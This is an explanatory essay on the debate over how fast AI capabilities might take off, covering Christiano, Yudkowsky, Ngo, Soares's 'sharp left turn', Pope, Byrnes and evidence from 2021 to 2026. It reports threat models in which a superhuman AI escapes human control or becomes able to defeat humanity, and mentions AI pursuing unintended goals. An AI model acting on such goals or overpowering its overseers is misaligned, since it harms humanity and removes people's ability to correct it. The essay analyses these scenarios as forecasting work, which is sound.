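Yudkowsky made a related complaint in September 2021, the day after his conversation with Christiano. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that people could find out but few know. On his reading, Christiano's slow takeoff requires a world without secrets, where nobody can spend $1 billion on the path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks technology often advances differently. He points out that the Wright brothers were a tiny part of all transport research,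 and that no team comparable to AlphaGo's was trying to build the same kind of program. He grants that dozens of firms may already be on the path to AGI.

Christiano had replied to the AlphaGo example in the conversation itself. He argued that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them, and that Go programs jumped when a large laboratory took the lead from individual programmers. Even then, he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects people to spend enormous sums on every technology that matters for AGI, so the leading projects will already have made the easy improvements. He thinks one trick can still turn a single team's useless system into a working one, and that this happens all the time, but rarely to the best system in the world.

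AI Impacts considers an extreme version of the worry, that intelligence might be one simple algorithm which somebody will eventually find. It replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. Anyone who expects a jump therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence is simpler than those inventions. One reason people give is that evolution found it quickly, so this argument again depends on the human example.

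### When a late idea meets more compute

Ngo thinks AI differs from most technologies because people design only its general outline, and a training program using a huge amount of computing power fills in the rest. The supply of computing power grows every year whether or not anyone has a new idea. The effect of a late idea depends on whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements.

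Compute and ideas are substitutes if an idea matters less when there is more compute, for instance because it saves a fixed amount of calculation. They are complements if an idea matters more when there is more compute. In that case, years of growing compute create an overhang, a stock of unused resources that one new insight can suddenly make useful.

Suppose compute starts at 1 unit and quadruples every year, and the existing method's performance is the fourth root of compute. One new idea would raise performance to the square root of compute. Another would save only 16 units of compute.

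| Years before anyone finds the idea | Compute | Performance of the old method | Gain from the square-root idea | Gain from the idea that saves 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 times | 19% |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 4 times | 1.5% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 8 | 8 times | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 32 | 32 times | almost nothing |

The old method's performance doubles every two years, so finding the square-root idea after six years brings six years of progress at once. Each year of delay adds a year to the jump, so a ten-year jump, the size that AI Impacts considers rare, would require the idea to go unnoticed for ten years.

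A neglected idea can cause a jump only if people keep neglecting it after it becomes better than the existing method. Neural networks did poorly for decades partly because computers were too slow for them, but researchers may also have kept ignoring them after they became competitive. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet misclassified about 15% of the images in the main image-recognition contest, while the best rival entry misclassified about 26%. That was a large improvement for a single year, in a field where most people had been working on other methods.

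Ngo is very unsure whether ideas and compute are substitutes or complements in AI. His best guess is that they used to be substitutes, when programmers wrote much of their own knowledge into their systems. He finds it more plausible that they are now complements, because researchers increasingly look for general methods that make good use of more compute. He therefore thinks AI should be compared with fields such as DNA sequencing, where an essential resource became exponentially cheaper, rather than with technology in general. Nobody in the debate seems to have made that comparison.

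Modern laboratories can partly protect against this kind of surprise by testing an idea on a small system and estimating how it will do on a large one. In the example, a small experiment would show that the square-root idea already doubles performance at 16 units. These tests would miss an idea that shows no benefit until a system is very large.

### Training for one thing and getting another

Even developers who constantly look for improvements may not understand their systems well. Ngo points out that developers know little about what the numbers inside a trained network do, or what the training program is doing when it changes them. AI developers have much vaguer ideas about why their systems succeed than engineers have about the beams in a bridge, so they are more likely to miss an important improvement.

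Developers may also be unable to train for the abilities they want, a problem Ngo calls "capabilities misspecification". Good feedback may be too expensive, or the right practice environment too hard to build. They would then train AI on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to others. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which learned to predict text and could then handle many problems it had not been directly trained to solve. If AGI arrives the same way, developers will resemble evolution more than Christiano allows, because the general ability they want will be a by-product of training for something else.

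Ngo finds it plausible that, as Christiano says, this has so far happened only inside individual training runs. He compares it with the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. That problem had appeared only in isolated cases when he wrote in 2020, but many people expect it to become more serious as systems generalize more widely. He expects the same of capabilities.

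Someone could reply that fairly simple tasks in simple environments will be enough to produce AGI, leaving little to misspecify. Ngo thinks the strongest version of this idea is that language is the key ingredient. He doubted it partly because he expected language models to run short of training text. Developers have since trained them heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Some of the most valuable abilities improved because developers aimed at them, as Christiano expected. But developers also chose these subjects partly because they are easy to measure, which is Ngo's worry.

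### People can fill the gaps

An organism has to be good at everything its life requires. A chimpanzee that was gifted at engineering but couldn't find food would leave no descendants. AI doesn't have this constraint, because people can do the parts of a job that it can't. In a footnote, Ngo calls this a natural reason to expect AI's economic value to rise fairly continuously, even if developers overlook big ideas.

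Suppose a job has ten steps of equal length, and each year AI becomes able to do one more step almost instantly. If the AI had to do the whole job alone, it would be useless for nine years and replace the worker in the tenth. But if a person does the remaining steps, output per worker rises by 11% after one year, doubles after five, and reaches ten times its original level after nine. In the tenth year the person is no longer needed, and output depends only on how many copies of the AI are running.

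In this example, people get years of warning, but filling the gaps doesn't remove the final jump, because as long as one step needs a person, that person limits the whole process. Christiano expects a gentler change, because he thinks that by the time AI completely replaces people in a process, there will already be a clumsy automatic way of doing the last step, and people will only have been improving the result somewhat.

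AI Impacts discusses a version of the same problem using self-driving cars. By the time these cars are safe enough for governments to allow them everywhere, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might jump when the cars become common. AI Impacts replies that large discontinuities are rare even though one kind of process often replaces another, and that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them.

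### How often technologies have jumped

These replies rely heavily on large jumps being rare. AI Impacts' count of about five was provisional, since the group knew of several other likely cases and had not finished its search. The count also leaves out the first appearance of anything new. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one when the maker built the first. Because the previous rate of progress was zero, that jump was equal to infinitely many years of progress.

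Someone who expects a sudden takeoff could object that AGI will be the first of its kind, and the first of a kind can start at a high level. The first airplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that width from flying machines as wide as an atom. AGI might also start at a high level, on a measure that matters more than width. AI Impacts answers that any new ability important enough to transform the economy should also show up in an older and broader measure, such as how much profit a given amount of resources can produce. An ability that caused no jump in that measure would not be that important.

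In a rougher survey, a reader of the 2021 debate reviewed the histories of 50 technologies, from aviation to candle making, and judged that 12 of them (24%) had plausibly seen a big discontinuity at some point. Others replied that a jump at some point in a field's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular moment, such as the arrival of AGI. If a field has a 24% chance of a jump over a century, and a jump is equally likely every year, the chance in any one decade is under 3%. That is probably too low for AI, since jumps may be more common when a field is moving fast.

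The replies also disputed some of the 12 cases. The reader had counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor in modern computer chips, as a possible big jump. But the economist William Nordhaus's figures show that calculations per dollar improved at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Whether a technology jumped often depends on whether one measures the device or what people use it for.

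### What each side expected in 2021

In September 2021, shortly after OpenAI released Codex, a program that writes computer code, Christiano said that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better. Christiano instead expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and speed up programming very significantly long before AI could end the world. He guessed that Codex would quickly earn under $10 million a year and that its value would then double annually.

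He also estimated that the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before AI transformed everything. If spending instead went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, he said, his view would become more like Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky committed to much less. He said he was confident mainly about what happens after AI becomes very powerful. He would have no right, he said, to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if most programmers adopted a far better version within two. He expected weird prototypes that went from doing little to doing something enormous. When Christiano described companies investing and earning trillions, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He said he would be mildly surprised if AI were a big deal ten years later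 without anything like AGI.

Christiano objected that anyone who claims events have proved him right must have said beforehand what he expected. Without such a forecast, the later record is hard to score. A forecast that allows nearly any outcome can hardly be wrong, but it also earns little credit when a narrower forecast comes true.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that would be settled by 2025. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students solve six very hard problems over two days, and about 8% of them win a gold medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

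Yudkowsky and Christiano reached this question after failing to agree on a more direct one. Yudkowsky had listed outcomes that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a world economy that doubles in four years and an AI model that costs $10 trillion to train. Christiano did not expect a $10 trillion model either, at least until after the main danger from AI had passed.

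Neither expected AI to win a gold medal, so the bet was about how surprised each should be. Christiano scored it by comparing their probabilities. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%.

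Christiano set out conditions on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Developers had to finish the system before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems and could submit one final proof for each. Partly correct answers did not count. Shortly before the 2025 contest, the market's probability of gold was 45%.

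Google DeepMind had come close in 2024 with two specialized systems that scored 28 points, a silver medal. But they ran for two to three days, and experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the time limit. The contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI also announced a gold-level score that week. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI had not entered the contest and had tested its model on the problems itself. The market resolved to yes, and a reader reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

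Yudkowsky therefore won, but both men had given reasons not to make much of it. Christiano said neither had thought very carefully about the question. Few people had worked on getting AI to prove theorems, so there was hardly a trend to break. Theorem proving also mattered little to the economy, so the result would be weak evidence about progress in crowded and valuable fields. Still, Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on steady scaling. He added that he would raise it less if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, both of which happened.

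Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI's medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked only a small step. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems by difficulty, up to 50 for the hardest. The five that AI solved were rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many problems in the easier range. DeepMind's system had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The article argues that the real gain was in reliability, since the models had one submission for each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved. Because a medal has a fixed cutoff, gradual improvement can look like a leap in an easy year.

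The result did surprise people close to it. In *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast by the investor Sequoia Capital, the three-person team behind the result describes reaching gold in two months with general-purpose training methods. One of the three, Alex Wei, told Sequoia that he had considered gold in 2025 "really unlikely" when he joined OpenAI. Another OpenAI researcher said the result had surprised many of their colleagues, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

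A small team succeeding with a new method that few insiders expected to work so soon fits Yudkowsky's view. But no one pulled far ahead. Google solved the same five problems in the same week, and so did Harmonic, a company whose system writes formal proofs. Three groups got the same result using at least two different methods, which is what Christiano would expect when several competitors are trying.

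Mathematics is a harder case for his forecast of a slow passage through the human range. The same OpenAI researcher recalled that in 2024, laboratories were still reporting scores on grade-school problems. Two years later, AI was solving research-level ones. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set between those dates, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the increase. AI took a few years to cover a range that took chess programs about fifty, but that is still longer than the weeks that Christiano thought a very fast takeoff implied. He wrote in 2025 that progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile"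 of what he had expected.

### Smooth indexes and sudden jumps

Broad measures of AI ability have risen without a sudden jump. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's latest model, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, which is very close to the trend.

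The research organization METR estimates the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The figure doubled about every 196 days from 2019 and every 89 days from 2024, although a later correction lowered the newest values by up to 20%. This curve also became steeper without jumping to a new level.

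Results on a single test can look completely different. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose rules a player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The table shows the best scores from the ARC Prize Foundation's reports of March, July and September 2026. The last column is the points a model won divided by the points it lost.

| Date | Model | Score | Points won per point lost |
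|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |

The scores jump, but the values in the last column grow about 86-fold in the first four to five months and about 4-fold in the next six weeks. In both periods, they multiply by between two and a half and just over three each month. Three points can't establish a trend, but these are consistent with a steady monthly growth rate.

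Epoch AI's index rests on a similar idea. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises. The score stays near zero while the test is far too hard, climbs quickly, and then levels off near 100%. A steady gain in ability therefore produces a sudden rise on any single test. Someone who assumed a different curve would get a different scale, on which progress might speed up or slow down, so the index's smoothness comes partly from the choice of curve.

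An average across many skills can also rise smoothly when AI gains each skill suddenly, as long as the jumps happen at different times. If AI mastered a different one of twenty skills overnight every three months, the average would rise by five points per quarter for five years. If it mastered all twenty on the same night, the average would go from 0 to 100.

The index's steady rise is real evidence about AI progress, because the models' dates aren't used to calculate their scores. Yudkowsky expects that some core of general ability, once found, would bring many skills at nearly the same time. The record up to September 2026 shows many skills improving quickly but not all at once. This doesn't rule out such a core being found later, and the record covers only abilities that somebody has written a test for. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the decisive technology might bring no large gain on existing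 tasks but improve much faster on tasks that few people were studying. Christiano had himself given an example of this, saying that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared before people began testing models on the tasks where it helps most.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can also depend heavily on the software around a model. The foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, and on the same day it reported 99.9% for the model when the software used features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage its memory of the game. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other companies' models, but the 37-point gain came from a change outside the network. Ngo had this kind of simple and powerful change in mind, although developers found this one within six months of the test's release.

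AI Impacts wrote that it would consider jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI had produced at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure people had already been working on. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet that condition because the test was new and had no earlier trend to exceed.

### AI doing AI research

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to speed up AI research. Christiano's threshold is an AI that makes the whole field twice as productive. When Yudkowsky asked whether this included the journal editors who approve papers, Christiano replied that he meant the improvement in total output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice.

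According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to study.

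The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The share of projects that Claude leads also depends on a cutoff, so a modest improvement could raise it sharply if Claude had been just below the cutoff on many projects.

Outside researchers find smaller effects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes work on software development by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

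These figures can both be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI makes one part 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, total output rises by 30% when that part took up about 36% of the original time. Even if AI did that part instantly, total output would rise by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. AI research differs from ordinary software development, but a company can let AI write nearly all its code and still be far from doubling its research output.

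Epoch AI's index, a rough check on the final result, is rising at about the same rate as it did in 2024 and 2025. It would probably be rising much faster if AI had already doubled the speed of AI research, unless progress had become harder in the meantime. However, Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew mostly between February and August 2026, and models that benefited from that work may not be out yet. Either side could still be right about how quickly the next stage comes.

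### Investment, revenue and world output

Investment has followed Christiano's forecast more closely than Yudkowsky's. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to spend 77% more on data centers and other equipment than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. This spending covers more than the research Christiano had in mind, and it has not yet reached trillions. But Yudkowsky found this kind of growing investment hard to fit into his model, and it has grown without a tenfold leap in one year.

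Revenue rose faster than Christiano guessed. A product that began at $10 million a year in 2021 and doubled annually would earn about $320 million in 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Both companies sell much more than coding tools, so the comparison is loose. Anthropic had planned for a tenfold annual increase, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown in early 2026 at a pace that would mean an 80-fold increase over a full year, as Clubic reported in May. At that pace, revenue triples in a quarter.

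None of this is visible in world output, which still grows at roughly 3% a year. The two companies' combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year and all of it counted as additional output, AI would take about five years to lift world growth to 19%, the rate needed for output to double in four years. In 2021, Christiano also thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. No such year has happened. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused one, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true.

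Christiano's output-doubling test has no result yet. Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth until takeoff, while Christiano's view predicts that growth will climb first, and ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with both. One more year at 3% followed by three at 25% would double output within four years, and a one-year doubling after that would make the takeoff slow in Christiano's sense. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system led to a one-year doubling of world output soon afterwards, growth would have to rise very sharply in 2027 for the takeoff to count as slow.

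## Comparing AI training to evolution or to human learning

Christiano's reply addresses what evolution selected for, but not another assumption of the argument, that AI training plays the role evolution played for humans. Human abilities came both from evolution, which built the brain over millions of years, and from what people learned during their lives and passed on. The brain has hardly changed in the last 100,000 years, yet humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in that time. If training an AI is like evolving a brain, the AI's own learning might one day outpace its training just as suddenly, but this reason for expecting a leap disappears if training is more like a person's learning.

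### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022), the president of MIRI, compares AI training to evolution. He predicts a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities start to generalize far beyond anything it was trained on. He expects one team's system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without practicing its most impressive feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon even though evolution didn't select them for rocket engineering.

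He expects this because a system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from very different training tasks. Those lessons have a simple logical structure, much as the same few laws of arithmetic apply to apples and to money. A system that improves at enough tasks should therefore become generally competent, which is how he explains natural selection producing general competence without foresight. He does not mean recursive self-improvement, since humans far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

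When people object that someone else would have a slightly worse AI first, Soares replies that humans sharply changed the trends in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But people first flew less than 250 years ago, long after the human brain stopped changing much, so those trends are evidence about accumulated knowledge. Soares knows this objection and chose not to argue the point.

In a follow-up post, he adds culture to his case. Much of what modern humans can do comes from textbooks rather than genes, he says, so an AI's sudden gains might not come from gradient descent either. Gradient descent would slowly build a system in which a much faster process then starts.

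His prediction is hard to test in advance. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds without a sharp turn, but he could not say which ones. The steady progress of 2025 and 2026 therefore neither confirms his view nor clearly counts against it.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit only genes, which change very slowly. Humans overcame this limit when they began to pass on what they had learned.

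Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, the species still keeps the equivalent of 120,000 adjustments per generation. Pope thinks that brains had been improving smoothly, but that this mattered little until their learning could accumulate.

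A developer who copied evolution would train millions of tiny networks for billions of steps each, use the results to adjust the next batch slightly, and delete the trained networks. Real developers put most of their computing power into one large network and keep what it learns. They test designs on small models first. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubts that this testing and tuning used as much compute as the final training run.

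He concedes that developers usually train each new model from scratch, which throws away the compute they spent on older ones. But each generation uses much more compute than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 11% as much as the newest. If each uses only three times as much, the total is still only 50%. Even reusing all of that compute perfectly would bring a far smaller gain than humans got from culture.

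Pope's explanation doesn't depend on Christiano's. Christiano thinks that selection quickly changed its target, but Pope's explanation would work even if evolution had favored intelligence all along.

The archaeological record doesn't fit Pope's account perfectly. He says a process like evolution would necessarily go through a sharp turn once learners could build on their predecessors' progress. Yet chimpanzees already pass on some skills, and hominins made much the same hand axes for more than a million years. On Pope's figures, culture would merely match the pace of genetic evolution if one part in a billion of what people learn survived. The 100,000-fold increase from there to one part in 10,000 could have been very gradual. So even if AI had a similar bottleneck, removing it might not cause a sudden jump.

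Pope also goes too far in concluding that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. This would follow if the loss of learning at death explained the whole leap. But apes raised by humans still don't learn algebra, so something about the brain matters too, and his argument doesn't show how suddenly an AI might acquire it.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by two other routes. AIs could speed up AI research, with a sharp acceleration around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could gather their own training data, for instance by running rapid biology experiments. He expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before.

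### Selecting ideas and building on them

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, agrees with Pope in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thinks Pope explains only part of how human knowledge grew. Besides sharing ideas, people have to produce them, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Language models resemble humans in how much they can take in and pass on, which is the part Pope emphasizes, but Byrnes thinks they still depend on people for the rest.

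He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, could also improve without new information, because the rules of chess determine who won. In mathematics, software can similarly determine whether a formal proof is valid. But people built mathematics without such software by judging whether ideas made sense, and their judgment improved with practice. No program can reliably evaluate a military strategy or a business plan.

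Byrnes accepted that chatbots had some judgment, but he objected that they couldn't permanently revise what they knew, as a person does on discovering a mistake. In January 2025, he thought no public model could do the whole cycle to any significant degree. The Olympiad proofs of July 2025 show some progress in models' ability to judge their own work, though in a subject where answers are clearly right or wrong.

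Byrnes replaces the comparison with evolution with a thought experiment in which a designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa and then leaves them alone. When she returns, they have science and nuclear weapons, although nobody gave them bigger brains or better teachers. Today's AI models improve when people give them more compute, new data or new training methods. Byrnes would call it a sharp left turn if AIs began to learn on their own, as Ev's humans did. He distinguishes this from AIs doing AI research, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer descendants.

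| Writer | What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a person's learning | What corresponds to the human leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | AI training | What the AI learns by other means | Abilities that suddenly generalize |
| Pope | Mostly the search for better network designs, on which developers spend little | AI training | Nothing comparable, because developers already keep what a network learns |
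| Byrnes | Programmers designing the AI | AI training, which need never stop | AIs that keep discovering things without human help |

Byrnes's comparison seems the closest, because programmers design a learner and then let it learn, much as evolution produced brains that learn. But it implies less about speed than Soares's does. Byrnes thinks one training run with a better method could be enough for a sudden leap, though he would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years.

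### Agents, notes and models that teach models

Pope's argument fits training better than what follows it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. The frozen model learns nothing lasting from its users. An AI agent might spend hours working out how a company's software fits together, then lose what it learned when the session ends. In this respect it resembles Pope's animals.

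As a rough estimate of how much might be going to waste, suppose a company runs a million copies of a model and each writes 50 words a second. Together they would write about 4.3 trillion words a day. If the training set had ten trillion words, they would match it in under three days and write about 150 times as much in a year. Most of this text would be repetitive or wrong, and developers can already train on the useful parts. The neglected resource is therefore far smaller than Pope's billion-fold one, and developers can use more of it gradually.

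The simplest remedy is to let agents keep notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) says that the field now approaches continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training) largely by managing context, the text a model has in front of it.

Byrnes doubts that notes are enough. In the discussion of his March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra, which is then given linear algebra textbooks and asked to extend the subject. Every sentence relies on concepts the model lacks, such as matrices and eigenvectors. The model computes each word in a fixed number of steps, and its weights, the internal numbers set in training, don't change as it reads, so its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. A human student succeeds because her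 brain changes over weeks of study, and her finished notes wouldn't have helped her much at the start.

A commenter replied that a model can work through an idea in writing, so that later steps build on earlier ones, and that training could teach it to write explanations it can use. He added that AI research may not need concepts as new as linear algebra once was, because models are already trained on the relevant fields. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, which would be a good test of whether notes can do for AI what culture did for humans. But if the commenter is right that existing concepts are enough, AI could speed up its own development before anyone finds out.

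Developers can also move what a model has read into its weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. Training then makes the student answer as the teacher would, so the model no longer needs the demonstration. The method resembles culture as Pope describes it, in which one generation improves the next one's training data. It is also one of several partial solutions, as one would expect if the ability arrives gradually. But an expert still has to supply the demonstration, so the method helps a model keep good ideas but not find them.

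Models that train other models come closer to AI that improves itself. Pope mentions Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model rewrites its own answers and then trains on them. He accepts that this is more like culture than AI research is, but he thinks such training will soon run into limits, because an AI can learn only so much about a new field without experiments.

Byrnes rejects this as a measure of progress. Scientists use good theories to choose experiments, and some learn far more than others from the same amount of data. Suppose a project takes eight months of experiments and four months of thinking. An AI that thinks instantly would cut it from twelve months to eight. If the AI's better judgment also halved the number of experiments, the project would take four. Experiments still set a minimum time, but it is shorter than Pope's limit first suggests.

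Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dario Amodei had said it might be easier than it looks. If they are right and the solution is a single method that works on existing models, every copy could start accumulating knowledge within a short time, which would test whether a turn of this kind is sharp.

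### A different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, Byrnes argues that the leap will come from AI that learns more as the human brain does, not from language models. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which quickly takes them to roughly the level of existing human knowledge and then, he thinks, stops helping. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It would look useless for a long time, because language models would be better at everything. By the time it could do impressive intellectual work, it would already have overcome most of the obstacles to superintelligence.

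He thinks the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time. He also thinks that training might need only about one gaming graphics card, and that the takeoff would be sharp even without self-improvement.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its learning algorithm has to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found. This repeats premise 1 and has the same weakness, because a short description can take a very long search to find. Chimpanzees and mice also have a layered cortex, which Byrnes considers the key to human intelligence, so the cortex's basic design isn't enough to produce technology. But if the missing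 ingredient is mostly size, developers could add it far faster than evolution did.

Byrnes anticipates Christiano's objection that speed, scale and copying should make a brain-like AI useful before it reaches human level. He replies that progress stays slow only if something holds it back, and he can't see what that would be. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models improved through a long series of small steps largely because they depend on data and compute, so this pattern wouldn't recur with brain-like AI.

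A commenter on the essay objects that the main idea behind language models would also fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took years of research to get them this far. Developers could also combine a new method with imitation or existing language models, which would make the transition smoother. That combination seems likely, since a company with a good language model has every reason to try it.

Scott Alexander takes a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He is mainly answering people who think AGI must be far off if it needs a new kind of AI. He puts the chance of another comparable advance within three years at 25%, assuming that the last one came nine years ago and that a gap which has lasted *t* years will end within another *s* years with probability *s*/(*t* + *s*). He expects laboratories to turn to new methods only when language models stop improving,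 and he expects progress to continue from there at about the same rate.

Alexander's forecast depends on the new method needing about as much compute as the old one. If Byrnes is right that it needs a thousand times less than language models used in 2022, the laboratories' existing data centers would be an enormous overhang. Alexander says that any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. This available compute shortens his timeline, and it would also make Byrnes's takeoff more abrupt. How abrupt depends on how efficient the new method turns out to be, and the human brain shows only that an efficient one exists.

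### The human example in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", presents general intelligence as the source of human dominance. According to its online supplement, the chapter also covers whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could give the same answers, because these questions are about how far AI can go.

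The book also uses evolution to make an argument about goals. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why the helpfulness of today's chatbots shouldn't reassure us, Soares answered by comparing AI training to human evolution. Pope's objection applies here too, because he thinks people's values come from learning during their lives, which evolution doesn't supervise.

The book claims that humanity gets only one try at controlling superintelligence. Clara Collier, reviewing it in Asterisk, objected that this claim relies on a sudden takeoff, which the book hardly defends. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the claim doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. He argued that however gradual progress is, at some point an AI becomes able to defeat humanity, and nobody can test control methods on such an AI without risking that defeat. If Harms is right, the book needs the human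 example only to show how much power a more general mind can gain.
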